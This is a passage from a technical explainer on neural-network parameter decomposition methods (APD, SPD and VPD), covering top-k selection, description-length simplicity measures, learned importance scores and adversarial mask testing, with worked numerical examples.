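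### Choosing the top k

APD fixes in advance the number of components used on each input and minimises the remaining error. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of components with a non-zero effect on the output for each input, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

Keeping exactly k components for every input would be wrong for many inputs, whatever the value of k, because the number of active features varies. In the five-feature toy model, each feature is active with probability 0.05. In a batch of 2,048 inputs, on average about 1,585 have no active features, 417 have one and 46 have two or more.

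APD therefore uses batch top-k, a technique from work on sparse autoencoders. It pools the attributions from all the inputs in a batch and keeps the largest, so k is the average number kept per input and can be a fraction. For the five-feature model, Braun and colleagues set k to 0.211, which keeps 432 attributions in a batch of 2,048 inputs. An average batch has 512 active features, but not all of them need a component to be selected. In the idealised pentagon, a feature that occurs alone with a value below 0.309 produces no output, and its column gets an attribution of zero.

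Pooling also makes inputs compete with one another. Suppose a batch has three inputs and k is 1, so that there are three places:

| Input | Attribution of A | Attribution of B | Attribution of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Ordinary top-k would keep A for the first input, B for the second and C for the third. Batch top-k keeps A and B for the first, B for the second and nothing for the third. That is sensible if the network does little on the third input. But if the third input's attributions are low only because saturation made the estimates wrong, batch top-k drops every component that input needs. The components kept for an input also depend on which other inputs are in the batch.

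If k is too large, some inputs get more components than they need. Suppose one component could handle a feature, but two are selected for the input. Each can then do half the job, and the output will be just as accurate. The output-matching loss doesn't penalize this split.

If k is too small, some inputs have more active features than selected components. A component that handles two features then has an advantage, because it can serve both while counting as only one selected component. APD may therefore merge two mechanisms that should be separate, even though the merged component has a higher simplicity loss.

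Even setting k to the correct average doesn't avoid both problems, because the number of active features varies from batch to batch. Another toy model has 100 features, each active with probability 0.01, so an average of one is active per input. Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28 so that almost no batch would have more active features than places. They accepted the risk of splitting mechanisms to avoid merging them. (Their paper gives the batch size for this model as 2,048 in one place and 256 in another. Larger batches vary proportionally less, so with 2,048 inputs a lower k would have given the same protection.) In a post summarising the work, Apollo Research said it suspected that top-k caused the mixing of mechanisms that remained in the results.

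Sharkey told AXRP that the researchers tuned k by searching for values that produced the right answer. This is possible only when a network's mechanisms are already known, as they were for the toy networks. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why the minimum description length principle, which inspired the method, didn't determine k. Sharkey replied that one first has to decide how much output error to allow and how simple the components should be. Each such choice may have a best number of components, but he doubted that the principle would determine a single best decomposition overall.

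### Matching outputs and hidden activations

The output-matching loss is

```
L = D( f(x | θ*), f(x | κ(x)) )
```

where D measures the difference between two outputs. It can be the mean squared error or, for networks that output probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The comparison is with the target network's output, and the correct answer to the task plays no part.

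This loss changes only the components that APD kept for the input. Training them to produce the right output should also increase their attributions on similar inputs, so that APD selects them again. Filan asked why APD doesn't also train the discarded components to matter less, and Sharkey couldn't recall the team trying that. The faithfulness loss partly does this, as it did when it lowered the first weight of component 2 in the example above. In a linear network, if the kept components already give the right output and all the components add up to the target's weights, then the discarded ones must contribute zero in total. Two of them could still contribute 5 and −5, which the attributions have to rule out.

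Matching the final output may be too weak a requirement for a network with several layers. A few components might produce the right output by a different computation from the target network's, especially if inaccurate attributions lead to the wrong components being selected. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore added a loss for the difference between hidden activations in the two forward passes. This can also make training easier, because the components have a target at each layer rather than only at the final output.

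But matching hidden activations everywhere would be a mistake. In the pentagon, with only feature 1 on, column 1 alone gives the same output as all five columns, although the values before the ReLU differ. A loss on those values would penalise using column 1 alone for leaving out interference that the ReLU removes anyway, and would force the other columns to be kept too. Theories of computation in superposition predict that this kind of noise is normal before nonlinearities, so the extra loss for the ReLU network with 100 features compares the activations after the nonlinearity. Braun and colleagues leave open how to decide in general which activations to match.

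### Penalising attributions directly

APD's first version had no k. It added a penalty on the attributions themselves,

```
Σ_c A_c(x)^p
```

with p no greater than 1. Like the similar penalties that researchers use to train sparse autoencoders, this favours having a few large values over many small ones. With p = 0.5, one component with an attribution of 1 costs 1, while two components with attributions of 0.5 cost 0.71 each, or 1.41 together. The penalty is also steepest near zero. Reducing an attribution of 0.01 by a small amount saves ten times as much as reducing an attribution of 1 by the same amount, so weak components tend to fall to zero.

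This version would avoid the need to choose k and would train minor components to matter less, which is close to what Filan had in mind. It would still require choosing the strength of the penalty. Braun and colleagues tried it early on and found that it worked less well than top-k, but they didn't know why. They say they did not explore it thoroughly, so their result is weak evidence about whether the idea can work.

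One possible weakness of the penalty is that it relies more heavily than top-k on accurate attributions. In the sigmoid example, the component of 9 has an attribution of only 0.0004, so it would add almost nothing to the penalty even though the output depends on it. Top-k uses the attributions only for ranking, and its second forward pass can reveal a bad choice.

### Earlier work on pruning and masks

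Researchers estimated the effect of removing parts of a network long before they tried to decompose its weights. They usually did this to prune the network, which means making it smaller by deleting parts it doesn't need.

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a neuron as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly would take a pass through the training data for every neuron. They therefore imagined multiplying each neuron's activity by a coefficient, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and used the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient at 1 to estimate the effect of reducing it to 0. APD's dot product is the same kind of derivative, with parameter components in place of neurons and outputs in place of the error.

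Taking gradients of the outputs instead of the error avoids a problem that Mozer and Smolensky found. Squared error gave poor estimates of a neuron's importance once a network had nearly learned its task, because its derivative shrinks to zero as the output approaches the target. In one of their tests, one hidden neuron implemented a general rule that accounted for 15 of 16 cases, and another handled the one exception. With squared error, the exception neuron scored slightly higher than the rule neuron, at 0.033 to 0.029. With absolute error, the rule neuron scored 1.49 and the exception neuron 0.17. APD would face an extreme form of this problem if it differentiated the squared difference from the target network's output, because that difference is exactly zero at the target's own weights.

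Le Cun, Denker and Solla used this vanishing derivative in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989). They pruned individual weights after training had converged, when the first derivative of the error is approximately zero, and estimated the damage from second derivatives. For a weight u, the estimate is hu²/2, where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to u. They assumed that the damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the damage from deleting each one. In a handwriting network with 2,578 parameters, the estimates agreed well with the actual increase in error until they had deleted about 800, or roughly 30 per cent. Beyond that, the interactions between weights and the higher-order effects became too large to ignore. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included the interactions and reported that the simpler method often removed the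 wrong weights.

APD's first-order attribution is closer to this second-order approach than Braun and colleagues' contrast between the two suggests. If the damage from removing a component is the mean squared difference between the new output and the target network's, its leading term is second-order and equals A_c(x)², the square of APD's attribution. The dot product accounts for interactions among the weights within a component, which Le Cun and colleagues left out. It still ignores interactions between components, as must any score that treats components one at a time. For example, if the sigmoid's weight of 10 consisted of two components of 5, removing either would lower the output by less than 0.01, but removing both would lower it by 0.5.

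Other researchers have learned masks over weights instead of estimating the effects of removing weights. Braun and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber that trains a mask to find which weights a particular function depends on. This method requires choosing the function first and collecting a dataset for it. APD uses only the network's ordinary inputs and learns during training which inputs each component is active on.

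APD resembles learning many masks at once, one per component, with the masks required to sum to 1 for every weight. The earlier masks were limited to values between 0 and 1, but APD's can fall outside that range. For example, splitting a weight of 2 into 3 and −1 implies masks of 1.5 and −0.5. Pruning uses its estimates to delete the same parts for all inputs and keeps the smaller network, whereas APD uses its estimates to discard components for one input at a time and still needs all of them to reconstruct the original network.

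### Memory and computing time

Each APD component is as large as the weights being decomposed, so C components take about C times as much memory. For the toy model with 100 features, Braun and colleagues decomposed two matrices of 50,000 entries each using 130 components, which contained about 13 million numbers in total.

With a thousand components, APD would need about a terabyte of memory to decompose the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed with VPD. The model itself takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte. Each component is as large as the model, so a thousand of them would contain 67 billion numbers and take up 268 gigabytes at four bytes each. Training also needs a gradient for each number, and Adam, the optimiser that APD uses, stores two more values for each.

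A thousand components may also be far too few. In theory, only a network's parameter count, N, limits how many mechanisms it can hold. If C had to grow in proportion to N, memory would grow as N², since there would be about N components with N entries each. For the same language model, that would be about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers. Braun and colleagues describe this as the very worst case, and Sharkey called it a pessimistic upper bound.

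Some components are also wasted. APD updates the kept components far more than the rest, and some components "die", meaning that no training input activates them any more. The researchers therefore used 130 components to find 100 mechanisms. Sharkey expected a surplus of around a factor of two to be enough, rather than a factor of a hundred.

Computing time is another obstacle. Each step takes two forward passes, one backward pass for each output, and one further backward pass. On AXRP, Sharkey summarised this as two forward and two backward passes, counting all the per-output passes as one. The toy model with 100 features has 100 outputs, so each step takes 101 backward passes. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands.

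Braun and colleagues mention that random sampling might reduce these backward passes to one. This would involve giving each output a random sign, adding the outputs up and differentiating the total. Suppose removing a component would change two outputs by 3 and 4. The formula uses the sum of the squares, 25. With random signs, a single backward pass gives either (3 + 4)² = 49 or (3 − 4)² = 1, and these average to 25. Any one estimate can still be far off, which could disturb the ranking that top-k depends on.

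In the second forward pass, different inputs keep different components, so the network effectively has different weights for each input in the batch. A simple implementation multiplies each layer's input by every component separately and adds up the results for the ones kept, which takes about C times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

Braun and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders may take no less compute than parameter decomposition, since explaining a whole network would require an autoencoder of unknown size for every layer, plus more work to find the connections between them. They offer no measurements for this comparison. More practically, they suggest restricting the components, because theories of computation in superposition imply that a network with many mechanisms must store most of them at low rank or in only a few layers. A rank-one piece of a 1,000 by 1,000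 matrix takes 2,000 numbers to store, compared with a million for a full matrix.

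## Measuring how simple a component is

A decomposition could satisfy the sum condition and the ablation tests and still merge mechanisms that should stay separate, such as the first two columns of the pentagon. APD's simplicity loss has to prevent this, which requires a numerical measure of a component's complexity. Braun and colleagues derive one from the minimum description length principle, by counting the bits needed to describe which mechanisms a network uses on an input.

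### Bits for indices and bits for rank

Suppose two people both have the list of C components, and one has to tell the other every component's attribution on a single input. At α bits per attribution, sending all of them takes Cα bits. If most attributions are zero, the sender can shorten the message by sending only the nonzero ones, each with the index of its component. An index takes log₂(C) bits, because that many yes-or-no answers single out one item among C.

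With C = 1,024 components and α = 8 bits per attribution, the full list takes 8,192 bits. A message that lists only the active components uses 10 bits for each one's index and 8 for its attribution, so five active components take 90 bits. This message is shorter than the full list when at most 455 components are active.

This assumes that every component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. Braun and colleagues treat a component of higher rank as several rank-one pieces that the network always uses together. Each piece has its own attribution, but all of them share one index. Two such pieces cost 2 × 10 + 2 × 8 = 36 bits as separate components and 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits as one. In general, the cost of describing one input is

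```
cost(x) = sum over active components c of ( log₂(C) + α × rank(P_c) )
```

where rank(P_c) is the total rank of the component over all the network's weight matrices. The first term counts the active components, so it measures minimality. The second adds up their ranks and measures simplicity. The sum condition doesn't come out of this derivation, and Braun and colleagues add it as a separate loss.

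The weights inside a component add nothing to its complexity under this measure, because the receiver already has them. A rank-one piece of a huge matrix is therefore as simple as a rank-one piece of a tiny one.

### When merging pays

Two pieces that the network always uses together should clearly be one component. For pieces that it only sometimes uses together, the answer depends on how often. Take 100 inputs that each use at least one of two rank-one pieces, with C and α as before:

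| Inputs that use both | Bits if separate | Bits if merged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,600 | 2,600 |
| 50 | 2,700 | 2,600 |
| 40 | 2,520 | 2,600 |
| 0 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

Merging saves an index on every input that uses both pieces. On every input that uses only one, it wastes α bits on the rank of the other. If b inputs use both and o inputs use only one, merging pays when b × log₂(C) is greater than o × α, which is the same as

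```
b / (b + o)  >  α / (α + log₂(C))
```

This ignores the slight saving from having one fewer component in the list. In the example, the threshold is 8/18, or about 0.44. It falls as the list grows, because each index takes more bits. With about a million components, an index takes 20 bits and the threshold is 0.29.

Braun and colleagues describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition. If α is 0, rank adds nothing to the description length, so the shortest description uses a single component containing the whole network, whose index takes log₂(1) = 0 bits. As α grows, the threshold approaches 1 and the components approach rank one, except that pieces that always occur together are still merged at any finite α, because merging them removes an index without adding unneeded rank.

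So the principle doesn't determine how finely to divide a network until someone chooses α. APD's training loss also uses approximations of the two terms and weights them separately, so the threshold shows which way the losses push but doesn't predict exactly when components will merge.

### A trainable substitute for rank

Gradient descent can't reduce a matrix's rank directly, because rank changes only in jumps. A matrix with 4 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank two. Shrinking the 0.001 to 0.0005 brings the matrix closer to rank one, but its rank is still two, so a penalty on rank would not fall. The number of active components also changes only in jumps, but APD avoids this problem by fixing that number through top-k selection.

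For rank, APD uses a penalty on singular values based on the Schatten norm. It raises each singular value λ of a matrix to a power p, usually between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

```
penalty = λ₁^p + λ₂^p + …
```

As p approaches 0, the contribution of each nonzero singular value approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the rank. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) from the first section has singular values 4 and 2. With p = 0.5, its penalty is 2 + 1.41 = 3.41. A rank-one matrix with the same sum of squared entries has one nonzero singular value, 4.47, and a penalty of 2.11. With p = 2, both penalties would be 20, and low rank would have no advantage.

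In the pentagon, each column has one singular value, 1, and so a penalty of 1. Merging the first two columns gives a component with singular values of about 1.14 and 0.83, and a penalty of 1.98 when p = 0.5. APD adds up the penalty only over the components it keeps for an input. When features 1 and 2 are both on, the merged component has about the same penalty as the two separate columns combined. When only one of them is on, which is far more common, the merged component has almost twice the penalty of the single column for that feature.

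Unlike rank, this penalty also falls when a component gets smaller. Halving a column of the pentagon leaves its rank at one but lowers its penalty from 1 to 0.71. Braun and colleagues suspect that APD's components are somewhat smaller than the mechanisms they should match because this penalty conflicts with output matching.

Computing the singular values of every component in every layer at each training step would be slow. APD avoids this by storing each component's matrix as a sum of outer products, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and using the length of uₘ times the length of vₘ in place of each singular value. The two are equal only if the outer products are those of the SVD, but training tends to bring this about because the SVD gives the lowest penalty. For the same small matrix, splitting by columns gives two products of 3.16 and a penalty of 3.56, compared with 3.41 for the SVD. (The earlier objections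 to SVD don't apply here, because APD uses these outer products only to measure the rank of a component it is already training.)

### Rank-one subcomponents

The factorised form suggests a more drastic way to keep components simple, which is to allow only one outer product. Bushnaq and colleagues did this in SPD, whose subcomponents together approximate each weight matrix W:

```
W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ
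```

The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the number of rows or columns, so it can be large enough to cover mechanisms in superposition. One can still regard a subcomponent as a full parameter vector whose entries for all the other matrices are zero.

This removes most of APD's memory problem. Bushnaq and colleagues later ran VPD with 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices of the 67-million-parameter language model. Storing these subcomponents takes about 121 million numbers, roughly four times as many as the matrices contain but far fewer than the 67 billion that a thousand APD components would need.

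SPD has no simplicity loss because every subcomponent already has rank one and lies in one layer. But some mechanisms, such as two-dimensional rotations, need a higher rank, and others use several layers. SPD can represent these only as groups of subcomponents that tend to be active together, and in the SPD paper Bushnaq and colleagues identified the groups by eye. In one toy network, they interpreted 50 output-matrix subcomponents that were active together as one component of rank 50. In a similar network with two layers, they interpreted the subcomponents of both output matrices as one component spanning the layers.

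In groups like these, the sum of the subcomponents is informative, but the individual subcomponents mean little. A rank-50 matrix can be written as a sum of 50 rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and if the network always uses all 50 together, its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one decomposition over another.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

Sorting subcomponents by eye works only when researchers know what to expect. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore wrote a clustering algorithm, which runs after the decomposition and again uses description length. It relies on the learned scores, between 0 and 1, that VPD assigns to each subcomponent at each position in a text. It counts scores above 0.01 as active and the rest as inactive, and it treats a group as active wherever at least one of its members is. If there are k groups, and group i is active at sᵢ positions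 and has rᵢ members, the total cost is

```
cost = sum over groups i of sᵢ × ( log₂(k) + α × rᵢ )
```

This is APD's formula with groups in place of components. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Put every subcomponent in its own group.
2. Calculate how much merging each pair of groups would change the cost, and rank the pairs from best to worst.
3. Pick a pair at random, strongly favouring the top of the ranking, and merge it.
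4. Repeat until only one group is left.
5. Go back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the cost, and take the groups at that point as the components.

Step 3 includes a random choice because always taking the best merger can lead to a poor grouping that no single further merger improves. With the setting in the VPD paper, the algorithm picks the best pair about 18 per cent of the time and one of the best five about 63 per cent of the time.

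For two subcomponents that are equally common, the paper gives the condition for merging in terms of c, the share of one subcomponent's active positions at which the other is also active. Merging pays if α is less than c/(1 − c) × log₂(k)/2. This is the same threshold as before in another form. With 1,024 groups and α = 8, c has to exceed 0.62, which means that the two are active together at 44 per cent of the positions where either is. (The paper's formula for the cost of a merger contains a symbol that it defines as the number of positions where both groups are active. The threshold follows only if the symbol means positions where either is. Otherwise, merging two groups that never occur together would make their entire cost disappear.)

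The VPD paper interprets α differently from the APD paper. Its interpretation is based on describing a single input to someone who doesn't have the list of components, so the message must include the weights themselves. The value of α can't be taken literally under this interpretation. A rank-one piece of a 768 by 768 matrix contains 1,536 numbers, or 49,152 bits at 32 bits each, while an index among 10,000 groups takes about 13 bits. The merging threshold would then be 0.9997, and hardly anything would merge. Bushnaq and colleagues instead treat α as how much one values short explanations of single inputs compared with explanations that share their parts across a whole dataset.

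They say they did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses because most subcomponents were easy to interpret alone. The algorithm compares activity only at the same position in a text. Some attention mechanisms use one matrix at the current position and another at an earlier one, so the algorithm can fail to group subcomponents of the two matrices that belong together.

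### Why rank one is not simple enough

SPD's reason for dropping the simplicity loss turned out to be mistaken, because a rank-one matrix can contain more than one mechanism. For example:

```
[ 1  1 ]     [ 1  0 ]     [ 0  1 ]
[ 0  0 ]  =  [ 0  0 ]  +  [ 0  0 ]
```

The two matrices on the right read different inputs but write to the same output, so their sum has rank one. This happens whenever two rank-one matrices share a write direction or a read direction. If the network receives only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input uses one rank-one subcomponent whether or not the two are merged, and APD's formula gives 18 bits either way. If a few inputs use both mechanisms, merging slightly lowers the number of bits, because one active subcomponent replaces two.

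Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with a theoretical construction in which 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight, and those in a group either all read from the same neurons or all write to the same neurons, so their matrices add up to a single rank-one matrix. A decomposition into eight subcomponents uses one per input, as does the correct decomposition into 64, so a loss that only counts active subcomponents is the same for both. But each of the eight would respond to eight unrelated kinds of input, making them polysemantic, which the method is supposed to avoid.

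In practice, some VPD subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations had a strongly positive dot product with the read direction and the other when the dot product was strongly negative.

Their answer is to charge more per use for subcomponents that are active more often. For a subcomponent that is active at n positions in a batch, the frequency penalty is proportional to

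```
n × log₂(1 + n)
```

(In training, n is a sum of the learned scores, each raised to a power, so that it has a useful gradient.) Suppose a batch contains 6,400 positions and each of the 64 circuits is active at 100 of them:

| | 8 merged subcomponents | 64 separate subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Active positions for each | 800 | 100 |
| Active subcomponents per position | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency penalty per position | 9.65 | 6.66 |

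Separating the circuits lowers the penalty by about 3 per position, because log₂(8) = 3. Splitting a subcomponent into two equally common halves would lower it by about 1.

The frequency penalty doesn't separate mechanisms that often occur together, because VPD also penalises the number of active subcomponents. In the language model, this second loss had twice the weight of the frequency penalty. I calculate from the two formulas that, with those weights, splitting a subcomponent that is active at 1,000 positions and contains two equally common mechanisms lowers the combined loss only if both mechanisms are needed at the same time at fewer than about 8 per cent of those positions.

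The logarithm can be justified in terms of description length. Writing down a subcomponent's weights requires rounding them, and the rounding error does some damage each time the network uses that subcomponent. A subcomponent that is active more often therefore needs more precise weights to keep the total damage within a fixed limit. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent that is active four times as often needs one more bit per weight. The bits required grow with the logarithm of n, so the total sent at all n positions grows like n × log₂(n). However, Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this form largely because it worked in their experiments.

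The penalty also favours splitting some subcomponents that one could reasonably call a single mechanism. For example, if a subcomponent responds to cats and to cars, which never appear together, and writes the same thing for both, the penalty favours splitting it in two even if the rest of the network treats the two cases identically. Bushnaq and colleagues have no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they expect that rank may fail in other ways they haven't yet found. They also point out that researchers want a short description of the computation the weights perform, and that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for this.

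### The dependence on layers

Rank is a property of a matrix, and a network's matrices depend on how its designers divided it into layers. Braun and colleagues would like a measure that stays the same whenever two networks run the same algorithm, and they acknowledge that theirs doesn't.

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers can also read. Suppose a mechanism reads one feature, passes it through ten neurons and writes the result in one direction. If all ten neurons are in the same layer, the mechanism uses a rank-one piece of that layer's input matrix and another of its output matrix, so its total rank is 2. If five of the neurons are in the next layer instead, they can read the same feature and add their results to the same total, so the final output is the same. But the mechanism now uses rank-one pieces of four matrices, so its total rank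 is 4. With C = 1,024 and α = 8, its description length rises from 26 bits to 42. The Schatten penalty rises by a factor of 1.68 if p is 0.5 and the weights divide evenly between the layers.

APD can still find components that span layers, but this bias may make them harder to find. Braun and colleagues may have seen this effect in a network they hand-coded to compute four functions, with each function's neurons typically spread over different layers. In the decomposition they present, some of the output weights for two of the functions ended up in the wrong components. They suggest that the simplicity loss may have penalised those weights too heavily for being alone in a layer. But APD was also unusually hard to train on this network, which could explain the errors just as well.

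As a remedy, they tentatively propose replacing rank with some version of the weight-refined local learning coefficient, which estimates the effective number of parameters in part of a network from how much that part's weights can vary without worsening the network's performance. Because it isn't defined in terms of any matrix's rank, it might give the same value however a computation is spread over layers, but they did not test this.

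SPD and VPD still have the dependence on layers because each of their subcomponents lies in a single matrix. In the example above, the mechanism would need two subcomponents in the first network and four in the second, and the losses would count each one. Clustering could later group the four into one component with a single index, but their ranks would still add up to 4.

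## Learned importance scores and ablation tests

SPD replaces gradient attributions and k with small auxiliary networks, which it trains to predict, for each input, how far one can scale down each subcomponent without changing the target network's output. The prediction is a number g between 0 and 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues call the subcomponent's causal importance on that input. SPD then scales the subcomponents down by random amounts within the predicted limits and checks whether the output stays the same.

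### From a score to a random mask

SPD gives each subcomponent uvᵀ its own auxiliary network, whose only input is the dot product of v with the activations entering the weight matrix. In most experiments, this network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. A final step clips the network's output to the range 0 to 1, giving g.

SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

```
m = g + (1 − g) × r
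```

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, with a separate draw for each subcomponent and input. The mask is equally likely to fall anywhere between g and 1, so g is the lowest value it can take.

A network with a single weight can illustrate low, intermediate and high scores. Let its output be ReLU(wx) with w = −7, and split the weight into two subcomponents, A = 3 and B = −10, with masks a and b. On the input 1, the output is 0, and the masked network computes ReLU(3a − 10b). This stays at 0 for every a if b is at least 0.3, so A should get a score of 0 and B a score of 0.3. On the input −1, the output is 7, and lowering either mask alone changes it, so both should get a score of 1.

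| Input | Subcomponent | g | Mask if r = 0 | Mask if r = 0.5 | Mask if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 |
| −1 | A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

APD can get the input 1 wrong, because the ReLU is off and both attributions are zero. If SPD gave B a score of 0 on this input, about 15 per cent of the random draws would produce a wrong output, and training would raise the score.

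SPD trains the subcomponents and the scores together, so the scores also influence which subcomponents it learns. In this example, a single subcomponent of −7 would need a score of 0 on the input 1, because the ReLU outputs 0 at any mask value, and a score of 1 on the input −1. Its scores add up to 1 over the two inputs, whereas those of A and B add up to 2.3. SPD penalises high scores, so it favours the single subcomponent.

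Because every r is independent, each draw tests one of the combinations of partial removals covered by the strict definition of inactivity. If two subcomponents contribute 5 and −5 to an output, removing both completely causes no error. But if both have a score of 0, random masks produce an average squared error of about 4.2. The SPD paper credits Stefan Heimersheim with suggesting that the team train on an early version of this test, which they had previously used only to check finished decompositions.

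Since the auxiliary networks set only the minimum of each mask, they can't easily perform the target network's computation themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that SPD could use any method of predicting the scores, however complicated. With a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, a very complicated encoder might find features that the network itself doesn't represent. Their conclusion about SPD depends on how thoroughly the masks test the scores.

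### The four SPD losses

SPD trains the subcomponents and the auxiliary networks on the sum of four losses:

```
total = faithfulness + β₁ × reconstruction
        + β₂ × layerwise reconstruction + β₃ × importance

faithfulness   = (1/N) Σ_l ‖ W_l − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ ‖²
reconstruction = average over S draws of
                 D( output with all matrices masked, target output )
layerwise      = average over S draws and L matrices of
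                 D( output with only matrix l masked, target output )
importance     = Σ_l Σ_c g_c^p
```

Here N is the number of parameters, L is the number of weight matrices, and D is the squared error or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The reconstruction losses are averages over S draws of the masks, but one draw per training step was enough.

Masking every matrix at once gives a noisy training signal, so the layerwise loss masks one matrix at a time, leaves the others intact and still compares final outputs. If the subcomponents add up to the original weights, this is the same test with r equal to 1 in every other matrix, so it should hardly change which decomposition is best.

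Without the importance loss, the auxiliary networks could give every subcomponent a score of 1 on every input. No mask would fall below 1, and the reconstruction would be perfect. The importance loss lowers the scores, and the reconstruction losses raise them wherever the lower masks damage the output.

A simplified case shows where the two balance. Suppose a subcomponent adds c to a single output and nothing later in the network absorbs a change. If its mask is random between g and 1, the average squared error is c²(1 − g)²/3. For the toy model with five features, the SPD paper sets β₃ to 0.003 and p to 1, so the penalty is 0.003 × g. Leaving the layerwise loss aside, the total is lowest at these scores:

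| Contribution c | Best score g |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.067 or less | 0 |

SPD doesn't need a preset number of active subcomponents, k, because each subcomponent's importance score depends on how the output changes when its mask is lowered. An input with three active features can use three subcomponents, and an input with none can use none. Inputs in a batch also don't share a limit on the number of active subcomponents.

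Researchers still have to choose β₃, which acts as a threshold for how small an effect counts as negligible. Bushnaq and colleagues say its exact value matters much less than that of k. If unused mechanisms had exactly no effect and training were free of noise, any positive value would work, however small. Real networks in superposition have small amounts of interference, so the team suggests keeping the reconstruction losses no larger than that interference could plausibly cause. They also recommend checking that at least some scores reach 1 on most inputs, because β₃ is probably too high if they don't.

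The importance loss acts on scores, so it doesn't shrink the weights as APD's simplicity loss tends to. A score of 0.95 means that one can set the subcomponent anywhere from 95 per cent to full strength.

The exponent p can be greater than 1, which in a sparse autoencoder would reward splitting latents. With p = 2, an autoencoder could replace a latent with activation 1 by two similar latents with activation 0.5, and reduce the penalty from 1 to 0.5. If SPD split a necessary subcomponent into two halves, the network would still need both, so each would have a score of about 1 and the penalty would double.

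Training is also smoother than with top-k, which switches components on and off abruptly and gives the discarded ones no signal from the output. In SPD, even a subcomponent with a score of 0 almost always has a mask above 0, so the reconstruction losses can correct it.

Clipping the scores creates a smaller version of the same problem, because a score clipped to 0 or 1 would have no gradient. SPD avoids this by giving the clipping function a slight slope outside that range, which lets some masks fall just below zero. While developing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found that these negative masks made training unstable and caused some of the spurious splitting in the SPD paper. VPD keeps the masks at or above zero and changes only the gradient.

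### What random masks miss

The strict definition requires the output to stay the same for every permitted combination of masks, but testing a random sample of them mostly measures the average error. If that average were exactly zero, the strict definition would be met. In practice it never is, and the average can be small even when some combinations produce a very large error.

Suppose that 200 subcomponents have a score of 0 on every input, and that half of them always add 0.1 to some output while the other half subtract 0.1. Their contributions cancel when all of them are present, just as they contribute nothing when all are absent. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.4, and by more than 2 in roughly one draw in a million. But keeping the half that add and removing the half that subtract changes the output by 10.

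When the researchers applied the random-mask approach to language models, they found that they had underestimated this problem. An optimiser could find permitted masks that ruined the output. VPD therefore includes such an optimiser in training. It uses the same formula for the masks but chooses the r values, which the VPD paper calls sources, to make the error as large as possible:

1. Calculate the masks from the scores and the current sources.
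2. Run the masked network and measure how far its output is from the target network's.
3. Calculate the gradient of this error with respect to every source.
4. Move each source in the direction that increases the error, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat.

This is projected gradient ascent. For the two subcomponents that contribute 5 and −5, the squared error is 25(a − b)² if both have a score of 0. With a step size of 0.05, the search reaches the worst case in two updates:

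| Updates | a | b | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

VPD then trains the subcomponents and scores to reduce the error at the masks the search found. Training can raise the two scores to 1 or change the subcomponents so that they no longer cancel. The search cannot change the masks of subcomponents with a score of 1, since those masks are 1 whatever the source.

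### Adding up explanations of single inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues justify this demanding test by how they want to use a decomposition. It first explains single inputs by listing the subcomponents that matter on each. They hope to combine these lists into explanations of a narrow behaviour, such as closing brackets, then of broader behaviours, and eventually of the whole network.

For this to work, the combined list must still explain each of the original inputs. If the set S₁ is enough to compute the output on input x₁, and S₂ is enough on x₂, then a network containing both sets should give approximately the right output on both:

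```
f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂)
f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂)
```

The earlier decomposition into unrelated experts fails this requirement. The experts (1, 7) and (5, 1) each give the correct output of 1 on their own input, but their weights sum to (6, 8), so together they output 6 and 8.

The VPD paper describes an extreme case of the same failure, a decomposition with one invented component per training input. It reproduces every output, but it is effectively a lookup table and provides no information about inputs outside the training data. The strict definition excludes it because an invented component would generally change the outputs for other inputs.

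The argument supports a somewhat weaker test than the adversarial one. Combining explanations adds only whole subcomponents that matter on some other input, whereas gradient ascent can add any fraction of any unused subcomponent, including combinations that no set of explanations would produce. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest narrowing this gap by concentrating the search on sums of the subcomponents that matter on other inputs in the same batch.

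### Why complete robustness is too strict

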